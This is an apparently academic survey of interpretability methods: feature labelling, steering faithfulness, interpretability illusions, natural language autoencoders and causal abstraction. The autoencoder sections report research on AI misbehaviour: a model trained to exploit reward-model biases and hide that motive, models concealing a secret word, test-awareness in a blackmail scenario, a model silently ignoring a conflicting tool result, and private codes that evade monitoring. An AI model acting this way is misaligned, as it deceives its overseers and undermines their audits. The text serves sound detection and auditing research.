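Most explainers write a label from inputs alone, which is odd if a correct label predicts the unit's effects. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in a small Google model that is active on words like "on" and on certain verbs. It mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Someone who saw only the words that activate the feature would miss this effect.

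Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to label features by their outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the network's final state into a score for each token. An explainer then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores, which are those the feature promotes and suppresses most directly. This takes little compute, but it involves no intervention. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

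The researchers tested a label against outputs by steering the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. A language model then judged which of the three sets of texts matched the label, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on outputs generally did better on this test, and labels based on inputs generally did better at predicting activity, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually did better on both tests than labels based on either alone.

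Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the input-based and VocabProj labels of 100 SAE features by hand:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

So although 59% of the labels weren't similar, fewer were in outright conflict. One feature whose labels could be combined was active on text about business and competition and promoted the concept of war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". But the comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may well be more common among labels in general.

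A feature's effect on the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it when none are known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels and tokens to construct prompts for such "dead" features. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads from and adds to, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers, the blocks that contain the neurons discussed so far. Most of the successes came from prompts with a single word after the marker that opens a text, which suggests that the features had seemed dead more because the sampled text lacked the right inputs than because the network could not activate them.

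The faithfulness score that Puri and colleagues include in FADE measures how far steering can increase the presence of the labelled concept in the output. They have the model continue random texts with the unit at several different strengths, and a language model judges which continuations contain the concept. If R₀ is the share that do when the unit is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

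faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If 10% of continuations contain the concept at zero strength and 28% do at the best strength, the score is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that at some strength every continuation contains the concept.

The scores were low, averaging about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and about 0.17 for SAE features of the same model. In a separate comparison on SAE features, labels from the output matrix averaged 0.29 and labels from the strongest activating texts averaged 0.21. The output-matrix labels scored lower on clarity, at 0.38 compared with 0.57, because a list of promoted tokens contains no information about what activates the feature.

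A low score can mean either that the label is wrong or that a single unit has too little influence to change a whole continuation. The measure also misses units that suppress a concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduce the first problem by adjusting the steering strength until the model's next-token predictions change by a set amount, but this can require pushing the unit well beyond its normal range.

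### Directions that work without being used

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a direction can alter the output just as a label predicts, even though the network doesn't ordinarily use that direction.

For example, a layer's state might have just two numbers, (x, y). The number x tracks the concept, but no later part of the network uses it. The number y could change the output, but it is zero on all ordinary inputs. Input A gives the state (1, 0), and input B gives (−1, 0). An interchange intervention on x has no effect because later layers don't use x, and one on y has no effect because y is zero on both inputs.

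Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of A and B onto it are 1/√2 and −1/√2. To give B the value that A has along v, we add the difference times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The change has set y to 1, so the output changes. v correlates with the concept through x and affects the output through y, but the network never used x and y together. A researcher would wrongly conclude that v represents the concept.

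Such pairs of directions are easy to find in an MLP layer, because the next matrix maps many directions in the layer's activations to zero. Makelov and colleagues, for example, studied a task that depends on the order of names in a sentence. They found a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

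One could answer that the layer does represent the name's position, but in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this account is mathematically equivalent to their own. They find it implausible in general, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two components that pass on a feature would then contain such a canceling pair.

Wu and colleagues challenge the charge of illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). One good reason for caution about the charge is that nearly any direction in an MLP layer, including one the network uses, has a part that later layers ignore. Finding such a part therefore doesn't show that a direction is illusory. The test is whether activations along the rest of the direction also differ between ordinary inputs. In the example they don't, so removing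 the ignored part and repeating the intervention would expose the illusion.

The danger also depends on how researchers choose the direction. Makelov and colleagues were concerned with methods that search for any direction with the desired effect on the output, which can easily find a direction like v. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides the state into parts that carry as little information about each other as possible. This would rule out v, because in the example the projections onto v and onto the perpendicular direction both reveal whether the input was A or B. The method also intervenes in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. They found a direction there that encoded the position of a name, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

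### States the network never enters

The state (0, 1) resembles neither of the states it came from, and other interventions can have the same problem. An interchange intervention gives a unit a value it takes on one input but keeps the rest of the state from another, and the combination may never occur naturally. Steering can even push the unit itself past its normal range. Puri and colleagues didn't check whether the steered continuations were still grammatical, so a high score might come from text that repeats the concept and makes little sense.

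How serious this is depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to make a model more polite may not care whether the steered state ever arises by itself, as long as the output is good. But a label meant to explain why a model refused a request concerns a state that arose in normal use, so the evidence for it should come from values in the unit's normal range, and from combinations of values that are the same as or similar to those ordinary inputs produce. Choosing nearly independent parts of the state also helps, since their values can be recombined more freely.

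### Effects that other components hide

Ablating a unit sometimes changes nothing even though the unit matters. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is removed. If a second "Texas" feature becomes active whenever the first is at zero, the model will still answer "Austin" after the first is ablated, but this doesn't show that the model hadn't used the first feature.

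Researchers can look for backups by ablating units in groups, or by holding later components at their original values so they can't respond. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found low faithfulness scores for all the labelling methods they tried, which they attribute to redundancy in the network. They suggest measuring the effects of groups of features or entire circuits instead. That is reasonable, but redundancy can also be used to excuse any label that fails, so it should count in a label's favor only once changing the group has the effect the label predicts.

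### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort these claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which distinguishes questions about correlation, about the effects of changes, and about what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
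| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attempts to get around refusals |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same holds for other prompts |

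Joshi and colleagues argue that the last kind of claim also needs a specification of what stays fixed, even though a network, unlike a patient, can be run again on exactly the same input. Whether the model would have answered Austin without its "Texas" feature, for example, depends on whether the second feature, its backup, is allowed to take over.

A successful interchange intervention shows at most that changing a unit is sufficient to change the output. It doesn't show that the unit is necessary, or that changing a different unit wouldn't have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring a component to see whether the behavior returns and disrupting it to see whether the behavior disappears.

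In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half were judged to be worded so that they could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The strength of a claim was inferred partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of unclear language than of false results.

Several labels can fit a direction even if steering with it works in every test. Suppose that adding a direction to a model's state makes it refuse more often. The direction might represent refusal, harmful requests, caution, or a mix of these. Joshi and colleagues would say that the experiment has found a way to control refusal, but that calling the direction the model's concept of refusal requires more evidence. One could ask the steered model to classify requests without acting on them. If the direction represents harmfulness,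 the model should start to call harmless requests harmful. There is no reason to expect this if the direction only triggers refusal.

Each such test can rule out some labels, but only if researchers have an intervention for which the labels predict different results. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available experiments, researchers can't tell whether a direction tracks sentiment or topic. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that a direction keeps its role across different kinds of text, and ideally for a causal abstraction, in which interventions on many parts of the network match changes in a single higher-level model.

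## The view that a correct description lets the original state be rebuilt

Predictions about activity and interventions test a label for one unit, and someone has to choose which inputs or interventions to try. A reconstruction test covers the whole state at once. One model describes the list of activations at some layer in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the list from those words alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained the information in the state, because the second model had no other information about that particular state.

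The test needs no human graders and no answer key, a large advantage because nobody knows the right answer for most states. It also frees the description from a fixed vocabulary. An SAE can only describe a state as a sum of entries in its dictionary, and someone still has to label the entries, whereas a sentence can express a thought that no single entry stands for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that nobody has to ask a leading question. If researchers ask a model whether the user seems Russian, it might guess a plausible answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

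### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the same job as an SAE, but it rebuilds the activation from a passage of English. The method uses three copies of the language model under study. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations, one becomes the verbalizer, and one becomes the reconstructor. A single round trip goes like this:

1. The unchanged model reads some text, and researchers record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale h to length 1.
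2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In place of one token in the prompt it receives h, which enters the network where the numbers for a word normally would. It then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its final state into a guess, ĥ.
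4. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures the error.

Untrained copies can't do this. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage, the warm start. They cut off text snippets at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. So the verbalizer first learns to write descriptions that Claude guessed from the text, without access to the activations.

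In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce that error further. The reward does not favor readable English, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, training also includes a penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

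The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs reached about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing h̄. A description can omit a concept that an auditor might care about a lot and lose only about 0.01 of the score if that concept accounts for 1% of the variance.

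### What outside checks have confirmed

Besides using the score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of their case studies by other means. In one, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

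In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

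The reconstructor also lets people change the model's state by editing an English description of it. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and asked for the second. The descriptions suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

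A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention numbers. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

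In some tests, researchers build in the ground truth. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of its output may have come from its own memory of the training documents. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models already trained to conceal a secret word. They verbalized the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

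No such answer exists for whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect the belief. Descriptions mentioned testing on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but on less than 1% of ordinary user conversations. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised the rate, and steering away from it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful only for comparison, because the researchers counted a transcript as positive if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. On the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did.

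### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

Many of the individual claims in these descriptions are false. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026), a study from the MATS research program, reports that 64% of that NLA's claims about the theme of a text were true, as were 28% of its claims about a named person or thing and 24% of its claims about details.

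Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one would expect it to fall if reconstruction rewarded truth. They also removed claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. So the reconstructor responds to something correlated with truth, but the differences were too noisy to provide more than a weak check on any single claim.

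The MATS researchers tested the connection more directly by changing the warm start. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the same code and the same 20,000 documents. Claude wrote its usual summaries of the documents for one NLA and false statements related to them for the other. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 divided the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of the text. The researchers call the true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text and still be wrong about the model's computation.

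| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning raised the score but cut the share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

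Part of the explanation is that the false descriptions contained some truth. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation at that point. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, it still reached 0.67. They also suggest that false claims can be informative if they vary with the text in a regular way. This fits another of their experiments, in which they added a sentence to every warm-start summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every state, so it took up space without helping to identify any of them.

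These percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. The study used one small model and relatively little data, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, even though its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of either Qwen NLA. FVE is therefore a poor guide to truth across models as well.

There is a simple mathematical reason why reconstruction can't determine what the words mean. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and π any reversible way of rewriting text, such as exchanging "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur. Replace V with a verbalizer that writes π(V(h)), and replace R with a reconstructor that first undoes the exchange. The new pair recovers

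R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is exactly what the old pair recovered. The two pairs have the same score, but one of them calls cats dogs. Anything that favors the ordinary meanings has to come from elsewhere, from the reconstructor's existing knowledge of English, the warm start and the penalty.

NLAs can develop such private codes, though the released ones seem to be mostly free of them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on invented stories whose contents he knew exactly. Private codes appeared in all five standard runs, where reconstruction depended on false wording. A reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer made little use of the false wording but still used the true claims, which revealed the codes.

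Survey researchers faced the same problem much earlier. They often check a translated questionnaire by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate it back. If the result matches the original, the translation passes. But a bad translation can pass too. An overly literal Spanish translation of "I feel blue" is "me siento azul", which translates back to "I feel blue", although a Spanish reader would not take it to be about sadness. A skilled second translator can also guess the intended meaning of a clumsy sentence and correct it. Survey researchers therefore also test the questionnaire on people who speak only the target language, asking them what they think each question means. A reconstructor trained alongside its verbalizer can similarly learn to recover the original state from a faulty description, as a second translator could after learning the first one's habits.

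### Identifying a state and describing its role

Even without a private code, a description can identify a state while getting much else wrong. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for a Qwen model and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the claims, a figure he treats as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. The reconstruction score changed little under paraphrase but fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general topic.

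Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the same gap by giving the reconstructor of a released NLA two descriptions and checking which one produced a vector closer to the real activation. When the alternative described another conversation, the right description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original did so only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73% that includes chance. Changing one claim to a false one moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the real activation on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, about thirty times as much.

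Denamganaï had to treat the verbalizer's description as the true one. Since many of its specific claims are false, some of his comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. His test also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors want to know about the model's plans and reasons, which they can't check against a transcript.

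Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test can't support claims of that kind at all. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes its role in the network. Consider two descriptions adapted from their example:

- A: This state is active around apologetic words such as "sorry", and it represents a decision to break bad news gently.
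- B: This state is active around apologetic words such as "sorry", and it represents a guess about the reader's social class.

Suppose A is true. The first clause, which A and B share, is enough for the reconstructor to locate the state roughly. If the second clause doesn't affect the reconstructor's output, both descriptions produce the same vector and the same score. They can also tie when it does. Let the real state be (1, 0), and suppose the reconstructor turns A into (0.8, 0.6) and B into (0.8, −0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 in both cases. The second clause changed the reconstruction, but the score measures only its distance from the target. An intervention would separate the two descriptions, just as the Texas and California swap tested a claim about an intermediate step. Suppressing the state should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly if A is right, and affect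 how the model adapts to different readers if B is right.

In the reward experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did, so one could object that the experiment already tested a claim about a role. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering provided that test and the reconstruction score contributed nothing to it. They also think the result supports less than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim. The added vector might act much like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty, in which case the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition to answer in a certain way. They raise a similar doubt about test awareness, because a state that tracks artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also respond to all three manipulations without being a belief that this is a test.

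Their reading of the claim-removal experiment is also persuasive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed only claims about the input text, so the experiment can't show that true claims about a state's role improve reconstruction more than false ones. Related falsehoods had an advantage over unrelated ones, as one would expect if reconstruction depended on closeness to the right region of activation space and truth helped only because true claims tend to be close.

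A defender of the reconstruction view could drop claims about roles and say only that a description is correct if it captures what the state encodes. This narrower position is reasonable, and the secret-word and language-switching cases show that NLAs can often produce such descriptions. But it must be limited to broad content, because "trademark" and "copyright" are both claims about what the state encodes, and the score barely differs between them. It also assumes that what the verbalizer writes was in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, being a full language model, could infer things the state doesn't contain. For example, given a state associated with apologies, it might add a likely purpose based on how people generally write.

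### How to read the output

In line with these results, the NLA's developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving a specific claim more weight when it recurs at several nearby tokens, since they found that recurring claims were more often true. They compare factual claims with the original text and use other methods to check any hypothesis about the model's reasoning. So they would use an NLA mainly to find out what to investigate. An NLA is less suited to showing that something is absent. For example, in the auditing game, descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases but never the reward-model motive behind them.

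Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are scarcest for hidden goals and deception, where auditors need them most. They propose reporting the two parts of each description separately and marking every claim about a role as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The reconstructor can help researchers test a claim by comparing the vectors it produces from the original description and from one with the claim edited. If the vectors are the same, the score gave the claim no support. If they differ, a researcher can steer the model with the difference between them and check whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. In the blackmail scenario, a researcher could change "a constructed scenario" to "a real situation" and check whether the steered model still leaves Kyle alone.

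## The view that a correct translation preserves structure

A reconstruction test checks one state at a time, so it can't show whether a description fits with the descriptions of everything else in the network. The translation of temperature into average kinetic energy met a stricter standard, because it preserved the gas law. On one view, a translation is correct as long as it preserves the relations between terms, because a term gets its meaning from those relations.

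The view is most convincing for things that nobody can point to. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) describes a tradition, going back to the philosophers Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, of defining such things by their place in a theory. For example, a physicist can define "gravitational field" as whatever makes massive bodies accelerate depending on where they are and is determined by the distribution of mass according to a particular equation. To find the word for it in an alien's physics, we would look for the term that stands in the same relations to the alien's words for mass and acceleration.

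### Translating one theory into another

Logicians have made the idea exact. A theory, in their sense, consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms written in it. To translate theory T₁ into theory T₂, one replaces each symbol of T₁ with a formula in the vocabulary of T₂ and leaves words like "and", "not" and "every" alone. The translation is an interpretation of T₁ in T₂ if everything provable in T₁ remains provable after translation:

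if T₁ ⊢ φ, then T₂ ⊢ tr(φ)

Here φ is any sentence of T₁, tr(φ) is its translation, and ⊢ means that the sentence is provable from the theory's axioms. An interpretation is faithful if a sentence is provable in T₁ exactly when its translation is provable in T₂.

Aameri and Grüninger (2015), in *A New Look at Ontology Correctness*, give an example of an interpretation that isn't faithful, meaning that it adds a claim to the original theory. It translates the theory of linear orderings into the theory of the real numbers by replacing "x ≤ y" with "there is a z such that y = x + z²". Every axiom of linear ordering becomes a truth about real numbers. But so does "between any two things there is a third", which doesn't follow from the axioms and is false of the whole numbers.

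Strict and non-strict orders show what a perfect translation looks like. The axioms for a strict order are that nothing is less than itself, and that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. The axioms for a non-strict order are that x ≤ x, that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z, and that if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y. Each symbol has a definition in terms of the other:

x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y

x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y

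We can check that the axioms still hold. Suppose x < y and y < z. By definition x ≤ y and y ≤ z, so x ≤ z. We also need x ≠ z. If x and z were equal, we would have both x ≤ y and y ≤ x, which would make x and y equal, and we assumed they weren't. So x < z, as the strict axiom requires.

Translating a formula there and back also gives a formula equivalent to the original. "x < y" becomes "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", which translates back to "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y". That reduces to "x < y and x ≠ y", which is equivalent to "x < y" because nothing is less than itself.

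These two theories are definitionally equivalent, meaning that if we add to each the definitions of the other's symbols, we can prove the same sentences in both. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) describes such theories as ones that "say the same thing" in different vocabularies. The theories of the integers with addition and with subtraction are another such pair. *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem* (2023) mentions that addition and multiplication are not, because no formula using only one of them defines the other.

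An interpretation in each direction is not enough to preserve structure. *On Generalization of Definitional Equivalence to Languages with Non-Disjoint Signatures* (Lefever and Székely, 2018) also requires that a formula translated there and back be equivalent to the original. Without that condition, a pair of interpretations can hide a loss of information, as *Comparing theories* (2013) points out.

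Orderings that allow ties show how such a loss can happen. Suppose a restaurant guide covers only a sushi bar and a pie shop, and records only which is "at least as good as" the other. We can then define a as "better than" b if a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a. To get back from "better than" to "at least as good as", *Bounding and decomposing thin analytic partial orderings* (2014) gives a rule on which two things tie if they are better than, and worse than, exactly the same things. But suppose the guide's critic thinks the two restaurants can't be compared. Neither is then better than the other, so the rule counts them as tied, and the difference between being tied and being incomparable is lost.

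A failed translation can also show what a vocabulary lacks. Lefever and Székely report that relativistic kinematics, the part of special relativity that describes motion, can be translated into classical kinematics, but not the other way around. When they added a "primitive ether" to relativistic kinematics, it became definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics. The ether adds a fact about which bodies are really at rest, which relativity could not express.

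### Judging an ontology by its models

Knowledge engineers, who write ontologies as axioms for computers to reason with, often judge an ontology by its models, the possible structures that satisfy its axioms. Aameri and Grüninger call an ontology correct if its models are exactly the structures the engineer intended. Axioms that allow spurious, or unintended, models are too broad, like the label "animal" for the pets neuron, and axioms that omit intended models are too narrow, like the label "dog".

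Suppose an engineer wants axioms for qualities that each object has exactly one of, such as its position in space. She borrows an existing theory of points and lines, with points standing for objects, lines for positions, and "lies on" for "has". The borrowed theory has spurious models because it lets a point lie on several lines, which would give an object several positions. Adding the axiom that each point lies on exactly one line removes these models. Aameri and Grüninger give definitions under which the remaining models correspond one to one with the intended structures.

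Engineers often make the opposite mistake when they borrow a powerful theory. Some have used the real numbers as a theory of durations. This omits some of the intended structures and adds multiplication, even though the product of two durations isn't a duration.

An engineer can apply this standard because she knows which structures she intended. Nobody has a list of intended structures for a trained network. But researchers can run the network, change its parts and see what happens, so they can ask whether an interpretation has the same causal structure as the network.

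### Changing the network and changing the algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces it to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory and proposed it as the foundation for interpretability.

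Let N be a network and A a simple algorithm that someone proposes as its interpretation. The translation between them has two parts. A map τ turns a complete state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. A map ω turns a change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if, for every change i that ω covers,

τ(the state of N after change i) = the state of A after change ω(i)

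On this view, changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. The kinetic theory of gases has this property. If we speed up the molecules in a sealed flask and calculate the pressure from their impacts, we get the same pressure as if we translate their new speeds into a temperature and use the gas law.

Beckers and Halpern's version, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate group of neurons. τ doesn't depend on any neurons left over. Since networks often spread a value over neurons that they also use for other things, Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to rotate a layer's axes and then assign directions, instead of neurons, to variables. Rotation loses no information, so it is the counterpart of definitional equivalence, but an interpretation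 that people can read has to lose some information.

Geiger and colleagues argue that neural networks suit this method better than brains, economies or the weather do, because researchers can measure and set every part of a network exactly. Researchers still have to decide which changes the equation should cover. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interchange interventions, which give a part a value it takes on some real input.

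### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, stores the result at a location L₁, and then adds z. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but give L₁ the value it has on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The matching change in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the algorithm outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

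If the outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs, and the same test succeeds for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy measures partial success as the share of input pairs on which the outputs match.

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs. If the hypothesis is right and L₁ holds x + y, the network's output is always x′ + y′ + z, where the primes mark the source input, and the accuracy is 100%.

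Suppose someone wrongly claims that L₁ holds y + z and that the network adds x at the end. This algorithm also gives the right sum for every input, so checking the network's sums could not refute it. But it predicts that the output after the swap will be x + y′ + z′. That prediction equals the real output only when x − z = x′ − z′, which happens for 67,000 of the million pairs, an accuracy of 6.7%.

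The pair in the example is one of those 67,000. The wrong hypothesis predicts 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the network still outputs 12 but the wrong hypothesis predicts 15. A single successful swap can therefore be a coincidence, even in a network this simple.

The score also depends on the task. Suppose the network only has to report whether the sum exceeds 2, which it does for 990 of the 1,000 inputs. After a swap, both the network and the wrong algorithm will nearly always answer yes, so the wrong hypothesis scores at least 98%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless one knows how well a wrong hypothesis would score.

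Correct behavior doesn't guarantee a high score either. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly in all four cases. The proposed algorithm has two hidden variables, which makes 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Training on the swaps then raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers. So besides looking for a better-fitting algorithm, researchers can train the network to fit the one they proposed.

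Researchers can also use swaps to test whether a larger network has learned the structure of a task. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied networks trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" count as contradictory. An algorithm from logic solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. A network based on BERT answered 88% of the questions correctly, and swapping its internal states showed that it partly shared the algorithm's causal structure. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

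*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) considers a perfect match unlikely in any network trained on a complex task. A score of 80% could mean that a hypothesis is exactly right for most inputs and useless for the others, or that it fails occasionally on all kinds of inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the inputs into a region where the interpretation holds and a region where it doesn't, and look for what distinguishes them.

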